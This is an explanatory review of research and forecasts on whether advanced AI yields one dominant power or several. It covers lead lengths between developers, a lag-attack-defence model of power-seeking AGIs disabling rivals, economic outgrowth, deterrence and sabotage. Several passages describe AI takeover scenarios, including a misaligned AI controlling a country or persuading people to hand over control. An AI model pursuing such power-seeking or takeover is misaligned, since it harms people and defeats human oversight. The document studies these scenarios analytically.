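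On balance, the evidence suggests that AI research has diminishing returns. Under the scaling laws for language models, each time developers cut prediction error by a given percentage, they must multiply training resources by the same factor. Training algorithms have become more efficient at a roughly steady rate even though the number of researchers and their funding have grown quickly, which suggests that each unit of effort achieves less than it used to. However, these trends mostly reflect human research, and an AI system that could redesign itself might get different returns.

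### Measured gaps between released models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI later estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

This acceleration is a real example of Kokotajlo's correction. At the old rate, a rival 8 points behind needed a year to reach the leader's current score. At the new rate, it needs between six and seven months, though the gap in capability is the same.

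The leading model has also changed much more often. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months, the longest run after GPT-4's. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 on 31 March 2025 and lost the lead to OpenAI's o3 16 days later.

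These figures count models, not companies, so they make the contest between companies look somewhat closer than it is. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, for example, OpenAI's o3 is followed by o3-pro, also from OpenAI. Some of the 17 changes were therefore probably a company replacing its own model, and companies tend to keep the lead for longer than models do. Still, at least three companies have held the lead at some point since early 2024.

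In September 2026 the top two models on the index scored 167 and 165. At 14 to 15 points a year, two points represent about seven weeks of progress. That is less than half of 0.3 years, the shortest lead that Kokotajlo thought could be decisive, and he thought so only for progress 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Which model is ahead is also uncertain if these scores are no more precise than earlier ones. Epoch's 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5.

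Gaps are longer between some groups of developers. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average difference in score was 8 points, which would take more than six months to gain at the long-run rate of progress. One possible reason for the mismatch is that open-weight models catch up in jumps. A new release might match the best closed models from four months earlier, and the difference would then widen until the next release.

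The gap between countries is longer still. Epoch AI found that American developers had produced every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. The comparison appears to stop at about the end of 2025, so it may not describe the gap in late 2026.

The length of the lead therefore depends on which actors a forecaster counts. The leading company is weeks ahead of its closest competitor, but the United States as a whole has been months ahead of China. The lead between companies matters more if the forecaster expects American companies to remain independent. If the forecaster expects the US government to take them over or merge them, the lead over China matters more, because a merger would remove the closest competitors and leave a single project several months ahead.

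### What released models cannot show

The index covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company may use a system internally for months before it releases anything comparable. If the top two companies both wait three months, the measured gap between them is still accurate. If the leader waits six months and the runner-up waits one, a measured gap of seven weeks means a real gap of more than six months. If the runner-up waits longer than the leader, the apparent leader could be behind.

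In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition, continuing to use public research but no longer revealing their own. The published scores would then become less informative when a large lead was most likely to develop.

It is also hard to tell from a score how a company achieved it. Two models may reach the same score even though one company used a much more efficient method and the other made up the difference with more computing power. The first company has a lead in ideas that the index does not measure, and it could later turn this into a lead in capability by applying its method on a larger scale.

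Automated research could widen a hidden gap quickly. Suppose the leader starts two points ahead and its internal AI system doubles its rate of progress from 15 to 30 points a year, while its rival continues at 15. After six months the leader is 9.5 points ahead, which is more than seven months of progress at the rival's rate. If neither company has released a new model in that time, the public gap is still two points, or about seven weeks. However, the rival could also use its own internal system to speed up, and a seven-week gap leaves the leader little time to benefit alone.

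A single index also doesn't capture every kind of lead. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argued that projects pursue different capabilities, and that each capability improves quickly at first, then more slowly as researchers use up the easier ideas. Two developers with the same overall score might therefore be far apart in cyberattack or chip design. A lead in one of these could matter more than a lead in the overall score.

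### What widens or narrows a lead

A developer that sells access to its best system earns money for chips and staff, and attracts users whose data may help it improve. If it keeps the system to itself, it gives up this income, and investors may be unable to support it for long if competitors are growing rapidly. But a developer can sell access without revealing the underlying research, just as search companies have sold the use of their algorithms for decades without publishing them.

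Rivals can still learn from a stronger model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. This is usually cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. It helps followers get close to the leader but does not by itself take them past it. The leader can make distillation harder by releasing its model only to selected customers, which may lengthen its lead but loses it some revenue.

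Theft could remove a lead more suddenly. Stealing a trained model's parameters gives a rival the whole system at once, while a stolen research method is something the rival's engineers still have to understand and use. The rival also needs enough chips to run the stolen model widely, so export controls on advanced chips can limit the value of stolen models as well as slow down training. Controls aimed at China may lengthen the American lead over Chinese developers, but they don't give one American company a lead over another.

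Computing power favours companies that are already large, since they can run more experiments and train larger models. Diminishing returns limit this advantage, because each doubling of a company's resources cuts error by only about the same percentage. A company can lead its competitors without having more computing power than all of them combined. If computing power became the main input to the economy, a company with more of it than everyone else combined would already control a large part of the world's spending.

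Governments can do more than companies to concentrate resources. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's argument, Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerates, but he had doubts about whether a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying or political activism assisted by its technology. Companies with a technical lead can also lobby for regulations that make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

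OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 because of safety concerns. Such a pause can shorten a developer's lead. If a company with a seven-week lead stops all progress for two weeks while its nearest rival continues, it loses more than a quarter of its lead. It loses less if its researchers keep working during the pause, and nothing if the rival pauses for as long. A company that is seven weeks ahead therefore has a strong reason to seek a joint pause, while one that is seven months ahead could pause alone for several months and still be ahead.

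## When does a lead become a decisive strategic advantage?

A lead is a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) only if the leader can exploit it before its rivals can protect themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this in a 2023 draft. They imagine two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), defined as systems that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. The leader plans an attack that would permanently disable the follower, while the follower prepares a defence.

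### The lag-attack-defence model

The model has four durations:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the follower needs, after its own takeoff, to complete a defence.
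- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.

The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes before the defence is ready:

AT < LT + DT

Suppose an attack takes 60 days and a defence takes 30. If the lag is 20 days, the follower's defence is ready 50 days after the leader finishes its takeoff, so the attack comes ten days too late and the outcome is multipolar. If the lag is 40 days, the defence is ready after 70 days, so the attack succeeds and the outcome is unipolar. The dividing line is a lag of 30 days, the difference between attack time and defence time. If attack and defence take equally long, any lag is enough for the leader to win.

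Takeoff time does not affect the result. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack is ready after TT + AT and the defence after LT + TT + DT, so TT cancels. With a lag of 20 days and a takeoff of 100 days, the defence is ready on day 150 and the attack on day 160. If takeoff lasts only 10 days, they are ready on days 60 and 70, and the follower still survives with 10 days to spare.

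This conflicts with the usual view that a fast takeoff favours a single winner. Bostrom imagined a project with a six-month lead over its nearest rival. The project needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point where the AI system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover, which Bostrom thought would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that in their model a completed defence always holds, however capable the attacker has become. They accept that the shape of takeoff would matter again if the chance of winning depended on relative capability, which seems more realistic.

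The cancellation also requires both takeoffs to last equally long. Suppose the lag is 40 days and the leader's takeoff lasts 100 days, but the follower copies some of the leader's methods and finishes its own takeoff in 85 days. The follower's defence is now ready on day 155, five days before the attack, and the outcome changes from unipolar to multipolar.

This also holds only if takeoff speed leaves the other durations unchanged, which is doubtful. Whatever makes takeoff fast could also make AGIs faster at planning and acting. If attack time falls to 30 days and defence time to 15, a follower with a 20-day lag loses, because its defence would not be ready until day 35. If the lag also halves, to 10 days, the defence is ready on day 25 and the follower survives. So takeoff speed can still matter a great deal in this model, but only by changing the lag relative to the time that attack and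 defence take.

### How likely is a unipolar outcome in the model?

Nobody knows these durations, but a rough idea of their order is enough to give a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome. The leader always wins if the lag is longer than the attack time, or if defence takes longer than attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider someone who is confident that the lag will be months and that attack and defence will take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. This person might assign the following probabilities:

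| Durations, longest first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Unipolar |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Unipolar |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Either |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Either |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound because the leader also wins when the attack takes longer than either the lag or the defence alone but less time than the two combined. The figure illustrates the method and isn't the philosophers' forecast. It applies only if at least one power-seeking AGI exists and the leader attacks. Nearly all of the 0.92 comes from the belief that the lag will be the longest of the three durations.

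That belief depends on attacks taking days. The leading AI company is about seven weeks ahead of its nearest competitor by public test scores, which are only a rough guide to the lag between takeoffs. Seven weeks is plenty for an attack that takes one week. If an attack takes six months, the leader wins only if the defence takes more than about 130 days.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate the probability of a unipolar outcome from normal distributions over the durations. With averages of 15 days for the lag, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defence, and standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days, the probability is about 0.003. Raising the standard deviations to 10, 15 and 3 days increases it to about 0.26, so someone who is unsure about the durations shouldn't be nearly certain of either outcome.

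### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their case for expecting defence to be slower than attack on cybersecurity, where they think attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a defender's software has 100 flaws and each side has time to find one. The defender will almost certainly fix a different flaw from the one the attacker uses. But if both sides have time to find all 100, the defender can fix every flaw the attacker could use. The advantage therefore shifts towards defence as investment grows, a pattern Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take from a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe.

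Advanced AI could let both attackers and defenders search far more thoroughly for vulnerabilities, so the attacker's present advantage in cybersecurity may not last. This helps a follower only if it can find and install fixes in time, which may be hard for power stations and other systems that cannot easily stop for repairs. Even a clear advantage for offence would not prove that defence takes longer than attack. Extra investment could shorten attacks more than defences and still leave attacks taking longer.

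### Would the leader attack?

In the simple model the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then allow it to compare the expected value of attacking with the value of leaving its rival alone. If p is the probability that an attack succeeds, and V, F and N are the values of victory, a failed attack and no attack, the leader attacks if:

pV + (1 − p)F > N

Suppose a leader values a successful attack at 100, not attacking at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks if its probability of success is above 0.5. If retaliation or lost trade would lower the value of failure to −600, that probability must be above about 0.93. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless expect leaders to attack unless the penalty for failure is substantial, because a rival left alone might later overtake them and attack first. They expect followers to defend themselves almost always.

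Uncertainty about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive. In the case with an attack time of 60 days, a defence time of 30 and a lag of 40, an AGI might think it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower. If it leads, its attack will succeed. If it follows, its attack will be ready 100 days after the leader finishes takeoff, long after the leader could have completed a defence. Its chance of success is therefore at most a half if its rival defends, and attacking also leaves it undefended against a rival that may be ahead.

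This implies that secrecy could make a multipolar outcome more likely. Political scientists, however, usually expect secrecy to make war more likely, since states that know each other's strength can more easily agree on terms without fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AGIs will not bargain, mainly because a leader that grows stronger would have a reason to break any agreement later. If the AGIs could make binding agreements, secrecy might cause wars instead of preventing them.

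More rivals also make a unipolar outcome less likely, because the attacker must beat all of them. If it has a 0.92 chance of beating each one and the outcomes are independent, it has a 0.78 chance of beating three rivals and a 0.43 chance of beating ten. It may also have to divide its resources, which would lengthen each attack. But the outcomes may not be independent. Rival AGIs that run on similar software could share a flaw, and one attack might then disable them all.

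Even a complete victory in this model does not amount to a decisive strategic advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say the model does not suit a conflict between AGIs and humans, which would probably look more like a conventional war. An AGI that had disabled every other AGI could still face governments with armies and nuclear weapons.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also get a DSA without attacking anyone, by becoming much richer than all the others combined. Tom Davidson explored this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two countries growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. But once AI systems and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Davidson argues growth could then become superexponential, meaning the growth rate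 itself keeps rising. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

In his illustration, each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so that

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose a leading country produces 60 units and the rest of the world 40, they do not trade or share technology, and k is 1/3,000.

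| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 25 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 45 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 49 | 3,000 | 115 | 96% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it can describe growth only before it meets physical limits. Davidson thinks one country could produce nearly everything only if output eventually doubled every couple of years. He finds it plausible that technology would ultimately allow output to double within weeks.

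Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would grow faster than the American one. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. Davidson thinks an AI lead could take the United States past half on its own, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A quarter share can't itself grow eightfold, but the estimate makes sense if the multiplication applies to the ratio between the American economy and the rest. A ratio of 1 to 3 would become 8 to 3, which is a 73% share.

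No country can make everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be especially damaging in semiconductors, whose production depends on specialised firms in several countries. Davidson does not consider this a decisive obstacle. If a break in trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, each country's share of world output would stay the same, and a leader whose economy doubled every year or faster would soon recover. The leader might also threaten to cut off trade in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

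Davidson is much less sure about the spread of technology. Followers can copy a product more easily than the leader can invent it, and they can also use distillation. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their systems abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extended its controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

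In a published exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that copying the leader's technology would be too slow to matter. If one country's AI systems made technology progress 100 times faster than usual, he said, foreign engineers would still need months to take its products apart and reproduce them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI systems too. Kokotajlo agreed that this would speed up copying, but argued that systems six months behind would still be far too slow during an intelligence explosion. He thought even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

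Kokotajlo again relied on military history. He thinks a lead of 20 to 40 years has been enough for a small country to defeat a large one, and at 100 times the normal pace, six months equals 50 years of progress. The average American lead over China is seven months, which would equal about 58 years at that pace. By that standard it would also be enough, but only if it did not shrink as progress accelerated.

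Davidson granted that a six-month lead during an intelligence explosion could be enormous. But he said that if the software explosion ended after a few months while the industrial expansion continued for years, followers would get comparable AI systems in time to catch up. He also said that firms such as the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, whose machines are extremely hard to replace, could refuse a poor offer from the leader and wait to deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy such a firm, steal its data or build the machines itself. So they disagree mainly about how quickly an AI system could turn a lead in software into factories and robots.

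A single company would need to move even faster. In Davidson's example, it buys $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before it loses its monopoly on advanced AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion in those nine months. Davidson had estimated that capital would double about once a year after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company might have systems well beyond AGI by then.

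A leader that outgrew the rest of the world might still lose its position once technology reached its limits and others caught up. It could prevent this by claiming most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so those resources could give it a permanently dominant share. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

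### The RAND simulations

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how an economic lead might grow or shrink. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback widens until no feasible policy lets the follower catch up in time. The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and computing hardware. It assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely.

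These gaps affect one another. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The spread of technology works in the other direction. If hardware is plentiful and better technology does not directly speed up its own improvement, an initial lead grows only if

βρ > λₓλ_z

where β is how strongly wider use improves technology and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the technology gap and the gap in use change on their own, and both are negative in this case because the gaps tend to close. If each gap tends to close at a rate of 0.2 a year and β and ρ are both 0.9, the left side is 0.81 and the right side only 0.04, so the lead grows.

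Sytsma had little evidence for many of the model's parameters, so he drew them at random from wide ranges:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Technology gap's effect on its own growth (λₓ) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Same effect for the gap in AI use (λ_z) | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| Same effect for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| Effect of use on technology (β), and of technology on use (ρ) | 0 to 1 each |
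| Strength of hardware limits on AI use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Effect of extra income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Productivity of AI relative to human labour | 1 to 16 times |
| Leader's initial advantages in technology, use and hardware | 0 to 1 each |

He also varied how long the initial advantage lasts and whether investment responds quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. The following table shows the share of simulations in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the blocs started level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that gap.

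| Length of initial advantage | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Sytsma's short essay about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives this range as 40% to 60%, rounding the results of the same 4,000 simulations. But the essay treats the hundredfold gap as the definition of a decisive economic advantage, whereas the report uses it only to pick out extreme cases. By the report's definition, 76% to 80% of the simulations in each group produced a decisive advantage. In those that fell short of a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, so many of these advantages would hardly look decisive by then.

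These percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for λₓ, so they are not forecasts. A positive λₓ means that better AI speeds up its own improvement, which always makes the lead grow within the chosen ranges. Sytsma drew λₓ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62% of the simulations, or 2,500, should have had a positive value. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ. The gap therefore appeared in roughly 78% of the simulations with a positive λₓ and 5% of the others. Someone who thought a positive λₓ only 20% likely, but accepted the other ranges, should expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time.

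The 82 other simulations show that an economic lead can become extreme without an intelligence explosion. In 80 of them, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, which let it use more AI and earn still more. According to the essay, these gaps took a median of about 14.5 years to become hundredfold, compared with about 10 years when technology reinforced itself.

A slower process gives a follower more time to respond. Sytsma modeled a package of measures that slows the leader's research and limits its hardware, starting when the leader is five times as rich. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of cases with it. Starting earlier helped, but the package still worked only about a quarter of the time against self-reinforcing technology. The model has no alliances or wars, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic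 dominance would lead to military dominance.

### Deterrence and other obstacles to a DSA

Nuclear weapons might prevent even a very rich or technically advanced country from dominating the world. To disarm a nuclear rival, it would have to destroy or disable nearly all of the rival's weapons at once, including those on submarines, and intercept whatever survived. If 100 warheads survived and the attacker stopped 95% of them, five would still reach their targets. The threat of retaliation makes victory as well as failure worth less to the attacker, because a government could still retaliate after losing its AI systems. If victory becomes worth less than leaving the rival alone, no probability of success justifies an attack.

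Deterrence depends on what the leader values. A government that would accept almost any compromise to avoid losing a city is easy to deter. A misaligned AI system that had taken control of a country might care only about its data centres and power supply, and might think it could protect enough of them. Nuclear threats are also a poor way to stop economic growth, since a country is unlikely to start a nuclear war just because its rival's economy is doubling every year. But a government that expected to become powerless within a few years might take smaller military risks early on. Davidson deliberately leaves this possibility out of his argument.

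One such risk is sabotage. Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power threatens to attack a rival's AI project if it comes close to dominance. A small delay can be enough to deny the leader a decisive advantage. In the case with an attack time of 60 days, a defence time of 30 and a lag of 40, sabotage that delays the leader by 15 days reduces the lag to 25 and makes the outcome multipolar. Unlike the follower in that model, a state would not need its own AGI to stop the leader this way.

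Rivals can sabotage a leading project only if they learn of it in time. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a scenario in which a nuclear power secretly reaches superintelligence and uses its advantage to become dominant. The leader could also lengthen its lead by sabotaging its followers, which Davidson considered one of the strongest arguments on Kokotajlo's side. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers threatening preventive attacks to control AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

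Physical bottlenecks would slow a leader that needed new weapons or factories. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. If an attack required two years of production and the follower could build a defence in 30 days, the leader would need a lead of almost two years to win. An attack that used only software, or persuaded people to hand over control, would avoid most of this delay. Bottlenecks can also favour a leader that is already richer, as in the simulations where it outspent the follower on hardware.

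Defence could improve along with AI, especially if followers start work before they have an AGI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend giving defenders a head start with systems that automatically find and fix software flaws. These systems would also make it harder for a misaligned AGI to overpower people. If a follower completed half of its 30 days of defensive work before its own takeoff ended, a leader 40 days ahead would no longer win with an attack that takes 60 days.

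Without that head start, the leader's attack is ready ten days before the defence, so the leader has only those ten days to win. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers it implausible that several groups could hold a DSA at different times without one of them using it to entrench its power. The United States after the Second World War may be a counterexample. A government with ten days to decide might also not realise it had an advantage until after losing it.

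## How likely do forecasters and researchers think a multipolar transition is?

Very few people have published a probability that advanced AI will leave power with one actor, or with several. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The polarity problem* gives a figure of 0.92, but only to illustrate a method, and most researchers who favour one side don't give a probability. Nearly all the numbers come from two forecasting websites, whose figures for something like a single winner range from 3% to 64%, largely because their questions cover different things.

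### The Metaculus singleton question

The website Metaculus combines its users' probabilities for future events into a community forecast. Its forecast for *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) was 50% in October 2024, with 54 forecasters, and still 50% in February 2025. By November 2025 it had fallen to 33%, with 59 forecasters.

A few active users may account for most of the fall, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. Five new forecasters could hardly have moved a simple median that far. Individual forecasts also varied widely, which made a large shift easier. When the community forecast was 50%, the middle half of them ran from 17% to 74%. Users had left only three comments on the question by November 2025, so it is hard to tell what changed anyone's mind.

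The question is about economic output, although its title suggests Bostrom's singleton. The answer is Yes if the single most powerful AI system accounts for more than half of world output within five years of the first deployment of transformative AI, defined as AI that raises economic growth to 20–30% a year. Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted these criteria in a comment when the forecast was 45%.

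This is a demanding test. At 25% annual growth, the world economy triples in five years, so about two-thirds of its output at the end is new. To meet the test, one AI system would have to produce roughly three-quarters of all the growth, or less if it also took over existing work.

The 67% probability of No is a poor estimate of the chance of a multipolar transition. The answer could be Yes without any AI system ruling the world. For example, if all copies of a model counted as one system, one company's model could meet the criteria by doing most of the work in the world's offices and factories, even if governments could still break the company up. The answer would be No if an AI system had seized military control of the world but had not yet expanded the economy. Read literally, the criteria also give No if transformative AI never arrives, so some of the 67% may come from people who doubt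 that growth will ever reach 20%.

### Companies, governments and a second superintelligence

Forecasters think it much less likely that one company will end up on top. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate* (2024), which asks about dominance of the world economy, stood at 3% in July 2025, with 58 forecasters. It had risen to 6% by November. In the same month, 59 forecasters also gave 6% on a question from the Metaculus user will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*

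A 33% chance that one AI system produces half the world's output can be consistent with a 6% chance that one AI company dominates the economy, because the two forecasts cover five-year periods that start at different times. The first period starts with transformative AI and the second with AGI, which might come many years earlier. If there were only a one-in-four chance that growth reached 20% soon enough after AGI, the 33% chance of a dominant system would fall to about 8%.

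The dominant system might also belong to a government rather than a company, or it might have escaped its owner's control. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. If the US government merged the leading developers into one project, both company questions could resolve as No even though a single state was dominant.

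The highest figure comes from Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money. Isaac King's market there, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, was at 64% in December 2025. It had also been at 64% in April, but with only about 18 traders, the lack of change may just mean that nobody was trading.

King based the market on a prediction by the researcher Jacy Anthis. As Anthis explained in the comments, the answer is Yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before someone creates a second one. But a system could be more powerful than either the United States or China and still be weaker than the two together, so the market could resolve as Yes in a multipolar world.

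One trader objected that there might be many superintelligences with different strengths, none of them general. Anthis replied that a system must be generally intelligent to count, since otherwise many existing programs would qualify. King will judge such cases himself, taking Anthis's clarifications into account.

### Researchers who expect power to concentrate

Bostrom thinks the singleton hypothesis is more likely true than not, but his forecast sets no date and doesn't require a fast takeoff or even AI. In his book *Superintelligence*, he argues separately that an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would probably use it. Wu (2022) writes in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that Bostrom thinks the things that hold back human organisations, such as confusion, limited ambitions and trouble coordinating, would restrain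 an AI system much less. Wu objects that a system with several goals might do better by pursuing them without trying to control the world.

Yudkowsky has long expected capability to be concentrated after an intelligence explosion. The title claim of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about extinction and would apply equally if ten companies built superintelligence in the same month. The book is sometimes misread as a forecast of concentration.

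Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls it "clear" in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would leave militaries without it hopelessly outclassed within years, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which quotes the essay. He thinks this advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes MAIM deterrence, is more cautious. It treats a "strategic monopoly" by one state as a possibility, and says sole possession of superintelligence might make a country as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. This comparison gives no probability of a monopoly, which the proposal aims to prevent.

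*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) examines the conditions under which Aschenbrenner's forecast would hold. To gain a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power, the leading state would have to undermine that power's ability to threaten retaliation. The leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

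Kokotajlo is the only one of these researchers to have published a number. In 2019 he estimated a chance of at least 30% that a single project or AI system could gain a DSA in a slow takeoff, but he has since withdrawn his main argument for that estimate. He later led the team behind *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario in which power ends up concentrated. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez reports that his median date for superintelligence was 2027 when the scenario was published and later moved to 2029, and that he gives a 10–20% chance of a long plateau. These forecasts are about timing, and he attached no probability to the ending in which an American and a Chinese AI system divide the world between them.

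A detailed scenario is less likely than the general outcome it illustrates, because every added detail has to come true. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* giving only about a 20% chance to events moving as fast as the scenario described. Someone could give the whole scenario a 1% chance and still think concentration of power more likely than not, or find every step plausible and still expect several powers to survive.

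### Researchers who expect several powers

In 2014, Christiano thought it conceivable but unlikely that a small team with a billion-dollar budget could outcompete the rest of the world. AI companies have since had budgets many times larger, but his more general reason, that useful technologies spread, does not depend on the size of the team.

Hanson's *The Age of Em*, like *AI 2027*, is a scenario. Its economy of copied minds might double about every month, but so many minds and firms take part that none controls the rest. It is a counterexample to the idea that very fast growth must produce a single winner.

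K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that advanced AI is likely to consist of many specialised services, with no single agent pursuing goals of its own. This future is multipolar only if we count AI systems rather than their owners, because one company could own all the services. The Manifold market might not count these services, since Anthis requires a superintelligence to be general.

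In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge leans weakly against the prediction that a single self-improving system will outrun everyone else. Wu concludes only that competition among several AI systems is a "nonnegligible possibility", which even someone 90% sure of a singleton could accept. On attack and defence, Wu argues that a rival needs only enough power to resist, and thinks acquiring that usually takes less time than acquiring the power to dominate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the opposite, at least in cybersecurity. Wu adds that a leader cannot disable competitors it does not know about, which would make several powers more likely if small groups can build advanced systems in secret.

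The table puts these views together. A dash means that the forecasters gave no reason.

| Who | When | Event or claim | Judgement | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Oct 2024; Nov 2025 | One AI system produces over half of world output within five years of transformative AI | 50%; 33% | – |
| Metaculus | Jul 2025; Nov 2025 | One AI company dominates the world economy five years after AGI | 3%; 6% | – |
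| will_aldred's question | Nov 2025 | An AI company is a military power five years after AGI | 6% | – |
| Manifold | Apr and Dec 2025 | The first superintelligence overtakes every single government before a second exists | 64% | – |
| Kokotajlo | 2019 | One project or AI system could gain a DSA in a slow takeoff | 30% or more | A leader can hoard ideas (later withdrawn as the main argument) |
| Bostrom | 2005 | Life from Earth eventually forms a singleton | More likely than not | Political units have grown throughout history |
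| Yudkowsky | 2021 | An intelligence explosion concentrates capability | Expects it | Important abilities can appear suddenly |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage | "Clear" | Other militaries fall hopelessly behind within years |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | One AI system, or a coalition of two, takes control | Scenario, no probability | Automated research speeds up progress |
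| Christiano | 2014 | A small team outcompetes the rest of the world | Conceivable but unlikely | New technologies usually spread |
| Hanson | 2016 | Copies of human minds compete in a fast-growing economy | Scenario, no probability | No one firm or mind controls the rest |
| Drexler | 2019 | Advanced AI consists of many services | Expects it | Developers build systems for particular tasks |
| *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* | 2026 | One self-improving system outruns all others | Weakly doubts it | Training a successor takes months |
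| Wu | 2022 | Several AI systems compete and none dominates | "Nonnegligible" | Resisting takes less time than dominating |

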